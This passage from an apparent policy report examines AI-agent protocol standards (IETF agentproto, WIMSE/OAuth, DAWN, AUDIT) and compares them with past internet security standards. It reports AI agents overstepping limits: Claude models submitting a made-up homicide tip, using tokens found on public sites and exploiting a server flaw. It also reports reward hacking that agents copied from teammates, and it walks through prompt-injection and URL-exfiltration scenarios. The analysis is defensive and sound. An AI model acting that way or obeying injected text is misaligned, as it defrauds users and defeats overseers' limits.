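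Ted Hardie, the Area Director who had closed the MARID email group in 2004, suggested a narrower goal. The group would specify how to pass context, meaning the information that ties a conversation to a task, between several parties that do not fully trust each other. It would write the framework first. Rosenberg and others liked the idea. Stephen Farrell agreed that the scope should shrink but wanted to drop the framework. He thought that passing authorization between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown it could work safely. He suggested waiting until others had built a working example, then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

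The draft charter also excluded "AI agent behavioral security", which concerns what an agent does rather than how its messages travel. Altanai Bisht objected to ruling this out completely. She did not expect the protocol to solve deepfakes, but thought it could carry signals that help applications detect misuse, such as fake calls. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, who had requested the session, said that the OAuth working group should handle what an agent is authorized to do. Under that division, neither group would address an agent that follows a stranger's instructions while staying within its permissions.

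The meeting ended with plans for a new mailing list and a revised charter. DAWN's charter, approved in October, lists agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with, but that does not establish that agentproto's own charter has been approved.

### Treating an agent as a workload

The most developed IETF proposal on agents' permissions avoids inventing a protocol. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as the many small services inside a cloud company. The IETF already has a working group on identifying these, called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Their draft combines its methods with OAuth. For Ana's trip, the main steps would be:

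1. The system running the agent checks the agent's software and surroundings, then issues it a credential. The credential contains a unique identifier, is tied to a cryptographic key and expires soon.
2. Ana approves the agent's access through OAuth. The resulting token names both her and the agent, so that the hotel can tell an agent acting for Ana from Ana herself.
3. The hotel's own system may consist of many small services. It exchanges the token for a transaction token that covers only this booking. If the booking costs €180, a thief who finds the transaction token in a log cannot use it to charge €1,800.
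4. If the agent asks for something riskier, the authorization server can send a request to Ana's phone. Her click on "approve" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization unless the server confirms it.

The draft also forbids giving the AI model any of these credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them. This is a good rule that developers can follow today, but an injected instruction can still make the model request a harmful action, which the agent's software then carries out with valid credentials.

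Before any of these steps comes the hardest one, in which someone or something must translate a goal Ana states in ordinary language, such as "book me a trip", into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the goal a mission and leave the translation out of scope. They also note that the existing method for sending a request to Ana's phone works poorly when the agent needs her approval halfway through a job.

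Critics doubt that OAuth can be extended this far. In Vienna, Kathleen Moriarty said people had found that OAuth did not fit agents. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a separate protocol called AAuth, in which a mission provides the context for many interactions. Hardie thought the label linking a request to a mission should stay separate from the token that permits an action. Otherwise, software might treat proof that a request belongs to Ana's trip as permission to spend her money.

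Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that the workload approach deliberately uses short-lived credentials, but an investigation may start months after they expire. An audit is useful only if someone can still establish which person or company was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group's analysis would include a lasting record of ownership or assume that another group would provide one.

WIMSE has since taken up the draft. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists it under a name that marks it as a working group document. Hardt's proposal went to the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body for online identity. Flanagan describes a different proposal, also called AAuth, by Rosenberg and Pat White that extends OAuth.

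Reusing OAuth and WIMSE is the better starting point, because companies already run the software and researchers have spent years finding its flaws. A new protocol would have to go through much of that process again. But this experience mainly helps with identifying an agent and limiting its access. It is of little help in turning a spoken goal into permissions, which OAuth never had to do.

### Finding another agent

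In step 4 of Ana's booking, her agent had to find the hotel's agent. Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) is meant to standardize this step. It had a BoF in Vienna two days before agentproto's, and the minutes from the IETF (2026) show a similar dispute over scope.

Several proponents wanted agents to search by ability, for example to find one that translates French. Eric Rescorla, who edited TLS 1.3, thought this was implausible across the whole internet. He also saw a risk that a group limited to looking up known names would take on the easy part with "no plan to solve anything difficult". Benjamin Schwartz compared the useful part to asking whether anything nearby can print a PDF, which existing protocols may already handle. Muhammad Usama Sardar objected to leaving trust out, because a search might turn up malicious agents.

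The organizers narrowed the proposal. In late August, a steering group member, Roman Danyliw, blocked the draft charter with a list of questions, which the IETF recorded in *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The draft required the working group only to "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the information, and Danyliw asked whether the group could therefore ignore both. The version the IETF approved on October 22 requires integrity, so that nobody can alter the information unnoticed, but no longer mentions confidentiality by name.

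DAWN became an active working group with that charter. The charter covers discovery on a local network, inside an organization, and between parties that already have a relationship, such as a company and its customers. It excludes searching the wider internet, ranking results, managing agents' identities, and judging whether to trust an agent. If Ana belongs to a hotel chain's loyalty program, her agent could use a DAWN protocol to find out where to reach the chain's booking agent. The protocol would not help her agent find a cheap hotel in Lisbon or tell an honest hotel from a fraudulent one.

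### Tracing who approved an action

Suppose the hotel's agent hands the payment to a third company's agent, which charges Ana for the wrong room. Each company has its own logs, and it's possible that none of them shows the whole chain from Ana's request to the charge. Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) is a proposal to link these records. The IETF's description lists what an investigator would need to know, including who started an action, under whose authority, and how the permissions changed.

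On July 6, the IETF declined a first request for a BoF, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) presented a revised design in September, and AUDIT got its session in San Francisco in November. The agenda covered three uses: an ordinary user's agent, agents that set up a company's cloud services, and audits of conversations in sound and text. It also included half an hour for open discussion of scope and barred presentations of finished solutions.

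Common records would help Ana get her money back and might make companies more careful, but they would not prevent the charge. They could also reveal her travel plans to every company that keeps or reads them, so a good standard would have to limit what each party can see.

### The W3C and NIST

The W3C's agent work is mostly in Community Groups, which cannot issue standards. Its AI Agent Protocol Community Group was holding regular meetings by late 2025 (W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025)). Engineers from Google and Microsoft have worked in another group on WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. At an April 2026 meeting, a third group, which works on digital credentials, heard a proposal to add identity and delegation to MCP and banned bots from its mailing list (W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026)).

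In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between these groups and the IETF than one might expect. There is more overlap within the IETF, where WIMSE, OAuth, agentproto and AUDIT all deal with some part of an agent's authority.

In February 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and proposed a project to test how organizations could identify agents and control their access. It listed MCP and OAuth among the standards the project might use. Even without writing a protocol, NIST could give suppliers a reason to turn on protections that MCP leaves optional, if federal purchasing rules included its advice.

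### Who writes the drafts

Most of the people behind these proposals work for network companies or firms that sell identity or security products. The same pattern appears in two early DAWN documents, *Terminology for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Farrel, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)* (Akhavain, Moussa and King, 2026).

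| Work | Employers of its authors or proponents |
|---|---|
| agentproto | Huawei (3), Cisco (2), Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia; Rosenberg gave a personal address |
| Workload draft | Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
| DAWN terminology | Old Dog Consulting, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Infoblox |
| DAWN problem statement | Huawei (2), Old Dog Consulting |
| AUDIT architecture | Ericsson, Fraunhofer |

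The table lists no employees of Anthropic or Google, the companies that created MCP and A2A, though a Google employee, Wes Hardaker, co-chairs DAWN (IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names (dawn)* (2026)). It also includes no consumer organization, and no hotel, airline or bank, although agents will deal with such businesses on their customers' behalf.

Draft authors' backgrounds seem to affect which problems they choose. In July 2026, six of the 12 drafts listed in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* were about sending agents' messages over Media over QUIC, a newer protocol for live media. That approach suits companies that know networks and video calls well. The IETF has not yet made a decision that benefited one of these companies at users' expense, so this does not amount to capture. The more immediate risk is that the drafts lead to a sound protocol that the makers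 of popular agents do not want.

### Standardizing now or waiting for practice

Suhas Nandakumar gave a practical reason for acting early. Dozens of agent frameworks each send messages in their own way, and developers write custom code to connect them. Twenty frameworks make 190 possible pairs to connect, but with a common protocol each framework would need only one connector. Jennings added a security argument in Vienna, saying that some uses of agents may be impossible to secure with today's methods and that the IETF is good at finding such problems.

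Opponents can point to how much the protocols still change. MCP replaced part of its authorization design after three months and removed its sessions after less than two years. If the IETF had standardized those sessions in 2025, it would have published a design that MCP's maintainers soon abandoned. Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation might just be early experimentation. Eliot Lear, at the DAWN session, wanted the group to compare proposals and gain operational experience before deciding what to standardize.

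Waiting also does harm, as the missing authorization in MCP shows. Developers copied a design without access checks onto thousands of servers, and a later revision could not repair those servers by itself. But this is a reason to settle the basics early, and they are the part best proven in practice. Short-lived credentials, narrowly scoped tokens and signed requests already work in other systems, so the IETF has good reason to adapt them for agents now.

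A new session protocol has no such record. Its supporters could build it first and test it on real bookings between agents from different companies. If the maintainers of MCP or A2A then committed to using it, that would be much stronger evidence of need than a show of hands.

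## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the nine cases, the first standard appeared between one year and three decades after someone described the problem, and two cases still have no standard for AI. Three cases involved two technologies each, and each technology has its own row in the table.

| Case | Problem known | First standard | Majority use, or share now | What drove adoption | Effect on harm |
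|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption (TLS) | By 1995 | 1999 | After 2015; now 95–99% of Chrome page loads | Free certificates, browser warnings | Less eavesdropping, but nobody measured it; fraud continues |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 1994 | 2026 | About half of browsers by November 2025 | Browser makers' defaults | None yet, as no quantum computer can do the attack |
| Email sender checks | By 2004 | 2007 (DKIM) | 52% of popular domains have a DMARC record | Google's and Yahoo's rules | Exact forgery is harder; fraud losses rose |
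| Signed phone calls | No clear date | Before 2019 | 55% of calls arrive signed | US law | Unclear |
| Tracking signals | By 1997 | 2002 (P3P) | About half of measured sites obey Global Privacy Control | State privacy laws | Somewhat less tracking after an opt-out |
| Third-party cookies | 1996 | 1997 | Safari and Firefox restrict them; Chrome allows them | Apple's and Mozilla's own decisions | Probably less tracking in those two browsers |
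| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | 1990 | 1997 | 5.5% of domains | Hosts that sign by default | Unknown |
| Signed routes (RPKI) | 1997 | 2012 | May 2024 | Large carriers | Probably fewer major disruptions |
| App access (OAuth) | Mid-2000s | 2012 | Widespread; no known share | Companies that held the data | Fewer shared passwords; thieves steal tokens |
| Passkeys | No clear date | 2019 | 75% of surveyed users by 2026 | Apple, Google and Microsoft | Unclear |
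| AI crawlers | 1994, for crawlers in general | 2022 (robots.txt); none for AI uses | No finished AI standard | Search engines' need for access | Some AI page fetchers ignore the file |
| Agent protocols | By 2025 | None | Company protocols in wide use | AI companies' own releases | None yet from standards bodies |

A quick standard did not guarantee success, as the cookie rule shows. DMARC and post-quantum key exchange were widely used before they became standards.

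### Why standards take years

McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from a document's first draft to its publication as an RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, drew 20 RFCs at random from each of 1998, 2008 and 2018 and found medians of 365, 1,081 and 1,221 days. The samples are small, as Huitema warns, but they suggest that most of the slowdown happened before 2008.

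About 80% of the time for the 2018 documents went to the working group stage, and the rest went equally to IETF-wide review and final editing. TLS 1.3 took 1,576 days, while a small extension to a web protocol took 327. Some delays had nothing to do with disagreement. One document, which retired two obsolete ciphers, waited for months because the IESG had to choose a formal label for an older RFC and "no one was really actively pushing that discussion". It then spent another 99 days in final checks, mostly because one of its authors was busy as an Area Director.

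RFC authors are probably spending the extra time on revisions, since the time an RFC takes correlates strongly with its number of drafts. They also have more people to answer, with almost a quarter exchanging list emails with more than 25 people in 2015, up from 5.5% in 2000. McQuistin's team found that page counts had stayed about the same, so document length doesn't explain the slowdown. Newer RFCs refer to more earlier ones and contain more requirements per page, but neither feature correlates strongly with the time taken.

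*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) tested whether commercial conflict was a cause of delay. In its model, several companies each propose a design. Everyone gains from a better standard, but the company whose design wins also gains privately, for example by not having to rebuild its products. The losers will hold out unless the winner offers them something, and standards bodies discourage cash payments. Some delay is useful because the designs improve, but the companies argue for longer than is good for the group.

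*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition. Holding out can reveal which side has the better design, but the delay may do so much harm that picking a design at random at the start would have been better.

Simcoe measured the effect using 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. The measure of commercial interest was the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of organizations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses. Because a busy working group might be slow for many reasons, Simcoe compared standards with Informational and Experimental RFCs, which go through the same process but give companies much less to fight over. Standards took 774 days on average, while the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days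 to a standard relative to the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which amounts to a relative delay of roughly eight months.

This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows standards, but conflict was not the only cause of the slowdown. Documents that nobody had much reason to block also took longer, with the average rising from 221 days for those first submitted in 1993 to 692 days for those from 2001. The effect of conflict was clearest for application and transport protocols, while the estimate for the IETF's security area was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A measure of the patents held by participants' employers had no clear effect either, although patents contributed to the collapse of Sender ID.

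Do Not Track and AI Preferences fit Simcoe's account well, because in both groups any definition would have cost somebody money. The cookie rule is an exception, since it went through quickly while the advertising networks it threatened didn't know about it. Leaving out the companies that stand to lose can make a group faster, but those companies can still fight the standard after it is published. Some of DNSSEC's delays had technical causes rather than commercial ones.

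### A model of adoption

A standard spreads only if organizations decide that using it is worth the cost. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turned this into a simple model. Each user has a cost of adopting, *c*, and a benefit that stays the same or grows as others adopt. In its simplest form, a user adopts when

s + n > c

where *s* is the benefit of using the protocol alone and *n* is the additional benefit from others who already use it. Ozment and Schechter assume that this additional benefit grows more slowly as more users join, but a straight line is enough to show the main result.

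Suppose ten companies are considering two protocols. Adopting either one costs a company 4, and the company then gains 1 for every other company that uses the same protocol. The first protocol is worth another 5 to a company even if no other company uses it, while the second is worth only 1.

| Other companies already using it | Benefit if s = 5 | Benefit if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5: adopt | 1: wait |
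| 3 | 8: adopt | 4: wait |
| 4 | 9: adopt | 5: adopt |
| 9 | 14: adopt | 10: adopt |

The first protocol spreads without help. Nobody starts using the second, even though each company would have a net gain of 6 if all ten used it. Its tipping point is four users, so if a large customer required four of the companies to adopt it, the other six would follow by choice. A subsidy that cut every company's cost from 4 to 0.5 would also work, because even the first company to adopt would then gain.

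SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, was like the first protocol. Ozment and Schechter explain that SSH replaced older commands with very similar ones, and that people mostly used it to reach their own organization's machines. An organization that switched got nearly the full benefit immediately, whether or not others switched.

Protocols that prove who sent a message have an extra difficulty, because they do little good until receivers can refuse unsigned messages without losing too many honest ones. Suppose a mail provider receives 100 honest messages and 10 forgeries, and half of the honest ones are signed. Refusing all unsigned mail would stop the forgeries but also lose 50 honest messages. If losing an honest message does as much harm as accepting a forgery, refusing unsigned mail does more good than harm only once more than 90% of honest messages are signed.

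The provider could avoid this if it knew which senders always sign, by refusing unsigned mail from those senders alone. Ozment and Schechter proposed that domains announce that they always sign in DNS records secured with DNSSEC. DMARC later used the same idea, but most domains publish their policies in unsigned DNS records. Email therefore got much of the benefit that was supposed to make DNSSEC worth adopting, without needing DNSSEC.

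### How well the model fits

Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get past the tipping point, and the cases contain examples of most of them:

- A mandate penalizes those who do not adopt, as browser warnings did for unencrypted sites.
- A subsidy lowers the cost, as Let's Encrypt's free certificates did.
- Bundling adds something else that users want, as OAuth did with access to calendars and contacts.
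- A large organization, or a group acting together, can supply enough users to start with. A few international carriers did this for signed routes.

An incentive to adopt a security protocol can also reach too few users. Visa and Mastercard required online shops to use encryption, and shops and banks complied. But most other sites still had no reason to pay for a certificate, and as of 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for web servers, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. IPsec, a general protocol for encrypting internet traffic, became common inside companies' private networks but did not spread beyond them.

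On the IETF's side, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, 2008) lists the factors that help a protocol succeed. The first are meeting a real need, with benefits that outweigh the drawbacks, and letting people adopt the protocol gradually and still benefit. The next include freely available code and freedom from usage restrictions. Good technical design comes last among the factors for initial success. Protection against attack is on a separate list of factors that help a protocol succeed far beyond its original purpose. By this account, a protocol can become popular while it is still insecure, which is how most of the nine cases began.

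The two accounts largely agree, since a protocol that people can adopt gradually has a high *s* or a low tipping point. RFC 5218 also covers the role of code and licenses, which Ozment and Schechter would treat as part of the cost of adoption. Sender ID's license, which was free of charge but restrictive, shows why licenses deserve separate attention.

McQuistin's team found some statistical support for this in 155 RFCs that earlier researchers had labeled as widely deployed or not. RFCs that needed changes only at the two ends of a connection were more likely to be widely deployed, while those that might require changes across the whole internet were less likely, as happened with BGPsec. The sample is small and contains nothing published after 2011. Signed routes are a partial exception because they depend on many networks but still spread, with help from a few very large ones.

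The model fails where the organization that must adopt a standard also causes the harm the standard is meant to prevent. An advertising company loses by obeying Do Not Track, however many of its competitors obey, so there is no tipping point to reach. Only a penalty or a technical block will change its behavior.

The model also treats adoption as a yes-or-no choice. Under pressure, many organizations did the least that would count as adopting, as with P3P codes, DMARC policies and the grades on phone calls. A mandate can raise the number of adopters much faster than it reduces harm.

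Nobody measured *s*, *n* and *c* before these standards came out, so any result is easy to explain afterwards by saying the benefit must have been high or low. The model is more useful for asking what a proposed standard would offer its first user.

### Who wrote, who blocked and who walked away

Companies wrote much of the text in most of the cases, and this seldom hurt users. Large web companies shaped the final version of TLS 1.3, and mailbox providers helped design DMARC. Such work is becoming more concentrated. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten largest employers of RFC authors employed 25.6% of them in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020. They found no clear link between authors' employers and whether an RFC was deployed, but that doesn't rule out capture, because a standard that favors its authors' employers can also be widely used.

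Attempts to influence or block a standard had mixed results. The banks failed with TLS 1.3, as did Microsoft with Sender ID. The NSA got the document it wanted on standalone ML-KEM, and so far no identifiable users have been harmed. Advertisers gained the most when Do Not Track failed.

The clearest losses for users came when Netscape and Microsoft ignored the cookie rule and when nearly all advertising companies ignored Do Not Track. The IETF's safeguards against capture cover only how it writes and approves documents, not whether companies follow them.

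Commercial interest often helped security, as when mailbox providers fought spam and browser makers policed certificate issuers, but a company's support depended largely on whether the protection threatened its income. Google, for example, pushed websites to encrypt their pages, which does not stop it from tracking people on sites that carry its advertisements, but kept third-party cookies, whose removal would have directly affected its advertising business. Competition law also complicated the removal of cookies, so the comparison isn't perfect. A company whose interests match those of its own users can still harm other people, as Yahoo did when its DMARC policy broke mailing lists.

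### Limits of the evidence

These nine cases were chosen because they are well known. Researchers and journalists write about famous successes and failures, but not about standards that worked quietly or that nobody noticed. The proportion of successes among the nine is therefore very weak evidence of the IETF's or the W3C's usual success rate.

The cases are not independent. Google appears in nearly all of them, and some affected others. TLS, for example, reduced the need for DNSSEC. The shares in the table also count different things, including page loads, domains, routes and survey answers, so reaching half of all routes is not equivalent to reaching half of all domains.

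The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without a standards body. DMARC spread without the IETF's approval, but it relies on SPF and DKIM, which the IETF published. Browser makers also didn't wait for the post-quantum standard, but they worked from shared drafts. Without those drafts, Chrome and Cloudflare might have built incompatible versions, or they might have agreed on a design privately.

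Changes within a single case are better evidence of cause than comparisons between cases. For example, adoption of Global Privacy Control rose when California's law changed, and adoption of DMARC rose around the time of Google's and Yahoo's rules, although other causes may have contributed to both. OAuth and DNSSEC differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a single cause.

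## Which dangers from AI agents a protocol standard can reduce

A protocol controls what programs send each other. It can establish who sent a request, what permission came with it and when that permission expires, but not why an agent made the request. A standard can therefore reduce the dangers from AI agents that show up in the messages, but some dangers leave every message looking normal.

### Six dangers and their possible remedies

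| Danger | What a standard could specify | Who would have to adopt it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Signed requests, with identity checks in both directions | Agent makers and the services that agents contact | Genuine agents working for dishonest people |
| Excessive permission | Narrow permissions for a single task | Services, which must offer and enforce them | Harm within the limits |
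| Untraceable delegation | A signed chain back to whoever authorized the task | Every company in the chain | Disputes over what that person wanted |
| Slow revocation | Short expiry times and a common signal to stop | Issuers of credentials and every service that accepts them | Whatever the agent does before someone notices |
| Prompt injection | Labels for text from strangers, limits on actions | Agent makers and services | A model that still follows the text |
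| Harmful choices by the model | Approval steps and records | Agent makers, services and users who read the requests | The choices themselves |

Engineers have dealt with impersonation, excessive permission, untraceable delegation and slow revocation in other software, so they can adapt existing methods. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, an Internet-Draft (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), lists what a protocol for agents would need. Both sides of every connection must prove their identity. An agent that hands part of a job to a second agent must not pass on more permission than it has, and the second agent must be able to verify the chain of approvals back to the start. If Ana's agent may spend €60, it can let another agent spend up to €60. One company that does not take part breaks the chain, as with BGPsec's signed routes.

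Revocation is harder because an agent may use many services at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent that malfunctions, perhaps after a prompt injection, and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can cancel the agent's access token and block its internet address, but the agent can still move to other services. The paper proposes giving each agent an identifier that all services can recognize. Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire quickly, which they present as an alternative to explicit revocation. If a credential lasts five minutes, a faulty agent loses access within five minutes of the issuer refusing to renew it. But the issuer has no reason to refuse until someone notices the fault, which can take much longer.

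Labels are a weak defense against prompt injection, because the model still reads the stranger's text and may follow it. Limits outside the model are more dependable. Willison (2026) describes one that Anthropic built for Claude. An attacker might use hidden instructions to get Claude to add a user's private information to a web address and open it, which would send the information to the attacker's server. Anthropic's web tool therefore refused to open addresses that Claude had put together itself, however persuasive the instructions were. But the researcher Ayush Paul found a loophole, because the tool could also open links in web pages.

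### A payment Ana never wanted

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy a new pump for her broken dishwasher. The agent is allowed to spend up to €500 a month through her payment service. It opens a repair site where a criminal has hidden instructions for shopping agents to first pay a €240 "parts deposit" to a certain account. The agent mistakes the deposit for a normal step in the purchase and pays it.

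| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the page arrive unaltered from the repair site? | Pass: the hidden text was on the site itself |
| Did the payment request come from Ana's agent? | Pass: the agent signed it |
| Had Ana authorized the agent to make payments? | Pass: she did so last month |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Pass: €240 is less than €500 |
| Does the account belong to the named payee? | Pass: the criminal opened it under that name |

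A spending limit for this task would have reduced Ana's loss without preventing the theft. If she had allowed €60 for the pump, the payment service would have refused to pay €240. The criminal could have asked for €55 instead, about a quarter as much. If 1,000 agents with the same limit read the page, the criminal could still collect €55,000.

A list of approved payees would have blocked the payment, but Ana needed a part from a shop she had never used. The payment service could instead hold the first payment to any new payee for a day, which would help if she checked her account in that time. The service has to enforce these limits itself, because an agent that has followed the criminal's instructions may also ignore its own spending rules.

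Ana could also approve each purchase. Reddy and colleagues want agents to be able to pause and send an approval request that states the action and its possible consequences. The answer could be yes, no or yes with changes, and the agent would stop if no answer came in time. But the request goes to whichever agent is coordinating the job, and that agent may answer without asking Ana. Also, if the agent writes the request, it may repeat the criminal's story and call the payment a deposit for the pump. It would be safer for the payment service to send the request and show the payee and the amount from its own data.

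A good audit record would show that Ana authorized the agent last month, and that the agent opened the repair site at 10:04 and requested the payment at 10:05. Ana could use the record to show that she did not choose the payee, and investigators could use it to find other victims. The record would not prove that the page caused the payment unless someone had kept the text the model read. The model's own explanation would be weaker evidence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) points out that a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behavior. The record would also not settle whether Ana, the agent's maker, the repair site or the payment service should bear the loss, which is a question for contracts and courts.

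### What Claude did on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes failures of Claude models during testing and use by staff. Anthropic groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several cases.

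Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. On July 18, it found a police page about an unsolved murder, made up a witness's tip and sent it. Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later. The police told reporters that they did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

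This was partly a case of excessive permission. A tool that let the model read pages but not submit anything would have prevented it, and Anthropic could have built one without a standard. With a signed request of the kind Web Bot Auth is designing, the police could have immediately identified the tip as coming from Anthropic's software, but only if their website checked signatures.

Two other cases involved access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 found working tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In a separate project, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Tying tokens to a secret key, which the OAuth group recommends, might not have helped if these websites gave a token to every visitor's browser. Narrower scopes would have helped by limiting each token to the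 data that the map or dashboard displayed. OAuth has had scopes since 2012, but the website owners had not used them this way.

A protocol for agents would have helped least in the incident on a university's server. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it looked for another way in, found a flaw in one of the server's scripts and used it to run commands. Breaking in through a flaw like this bypasses the permission system, however well its designers specified it.

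Anthropic calls most of these failures "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of them, with the caveat that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A standard format for permissions could make a clear limit easier to state and enforce, but someone would still have to think of ruling out form submissions.

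Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so they show what kinds of failure happen but not how often. The company says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Audit records in a common format would make such checks easier, because an outside reviewer would not have to rely on the developer's account.

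### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams with a shared file listing each teammate's submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them.

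When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These exchanges would have passed every security check, because the agents were genuine teammates reading a file they had permission to read.

Vaid then varied the contents of the file or the team's chat. A standard could define messages similar to some of those Vaid tested, so the results suggest what standardized messages might achieve.

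| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A header stating that the file was for information only (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| A note stating that the test was faulty (gpt-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent's explanation for stopping, placed in the file | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the chat, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |

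Withdrawing an approval helped, but most agents still copied the cheat. Warnings also had to come early, since 82% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat when the check had already accepted the cheat. The "information only" header did very little, which is discouraging for efforts to stop prompt injection by labeling outside text. The comparison is loose, however, because prompt injection uses instructions, while the cheat was an example to copy.

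Rejecting cheats did not solve the problem either. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the file also cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. A protocol could carry the test results, but someone would have to write good tests for each kind of work.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than most of the messages. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result is not a sound basis for ranking developers. Still, two models that follow the same protocol and read the same file can behave very differently.

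Most of the experiments started with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. There is some evidence that cheats also spread between agents outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits suggested by other agents. The foundation cautions that the agents probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. It knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

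### Should standards be a tool for AI safety?

Chan (2025) argues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that society will need shared systems outside the agents to link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and remedy harm. Chan expects this infrastructure to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, is to the internet.

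The comparison with HTTPS is fair, but it also shows the proposal's limits. HTTPS reached most websites only after certificates became free and browsers began warning visitors about sites without it, and it never stopped website owners from being dishonest. Identifiers for agents would likewise need a gatekeeper to require them and someone willing to penalize misconduct. Phone companies already digitally sign many robocalls without stopping them. Still, Anthropic's cases support Chan's point about detection, since the police could not have traced the false tip on their own.

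Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) argues more broadly that international standards could spread safe practices across countries and companies, with help from trade rules and market pressure. Cihon had in mind bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which also write rules for how companies manage risk. Those rules could cover things a protocol can't, such as how a developer tests a model before release. They would be harder to enforce, because anyone can check whether a server supports TLS 1.3, but only someone with access to a company can check how carefully it tests its models. Many organizations did the minimum when outsiders could see only what they declared, as with P3P codes and DMARC policies.

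Others doubt that technical bodies should settle questions of value. Advertisers made this objection to Do Not Track, and it has merit even though they had an obvious interest in making it. Nobody elected the people who write IETF standards. Which of an agent's actions are risky enough to need a person's approval is partly a moral and political question, and a hospital, a bank and a teenager's parents would answer it differently.

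Engineers can't avoid such questions completely, because even a default setting favors someone. But they can build the mechanism and leave the policy to others. Global Privacy Control worked this way. It defined a signal, and California law set out what companies had to do when they received it. For agents, a standard would define how to ask for approval, and legislators, employers or users would decide when an agent must ask.

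### The privacy cost of identifying agents

The records that would help Ana recover her money could also be used to watch her. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A company tracking this person's browsing would learn that they had visited some airline websites, but the agent's instructions would reveal their medical condition, budget and plan to change jobs. If several services could tell that the same person was behind different agents, they could combine what each had learned.

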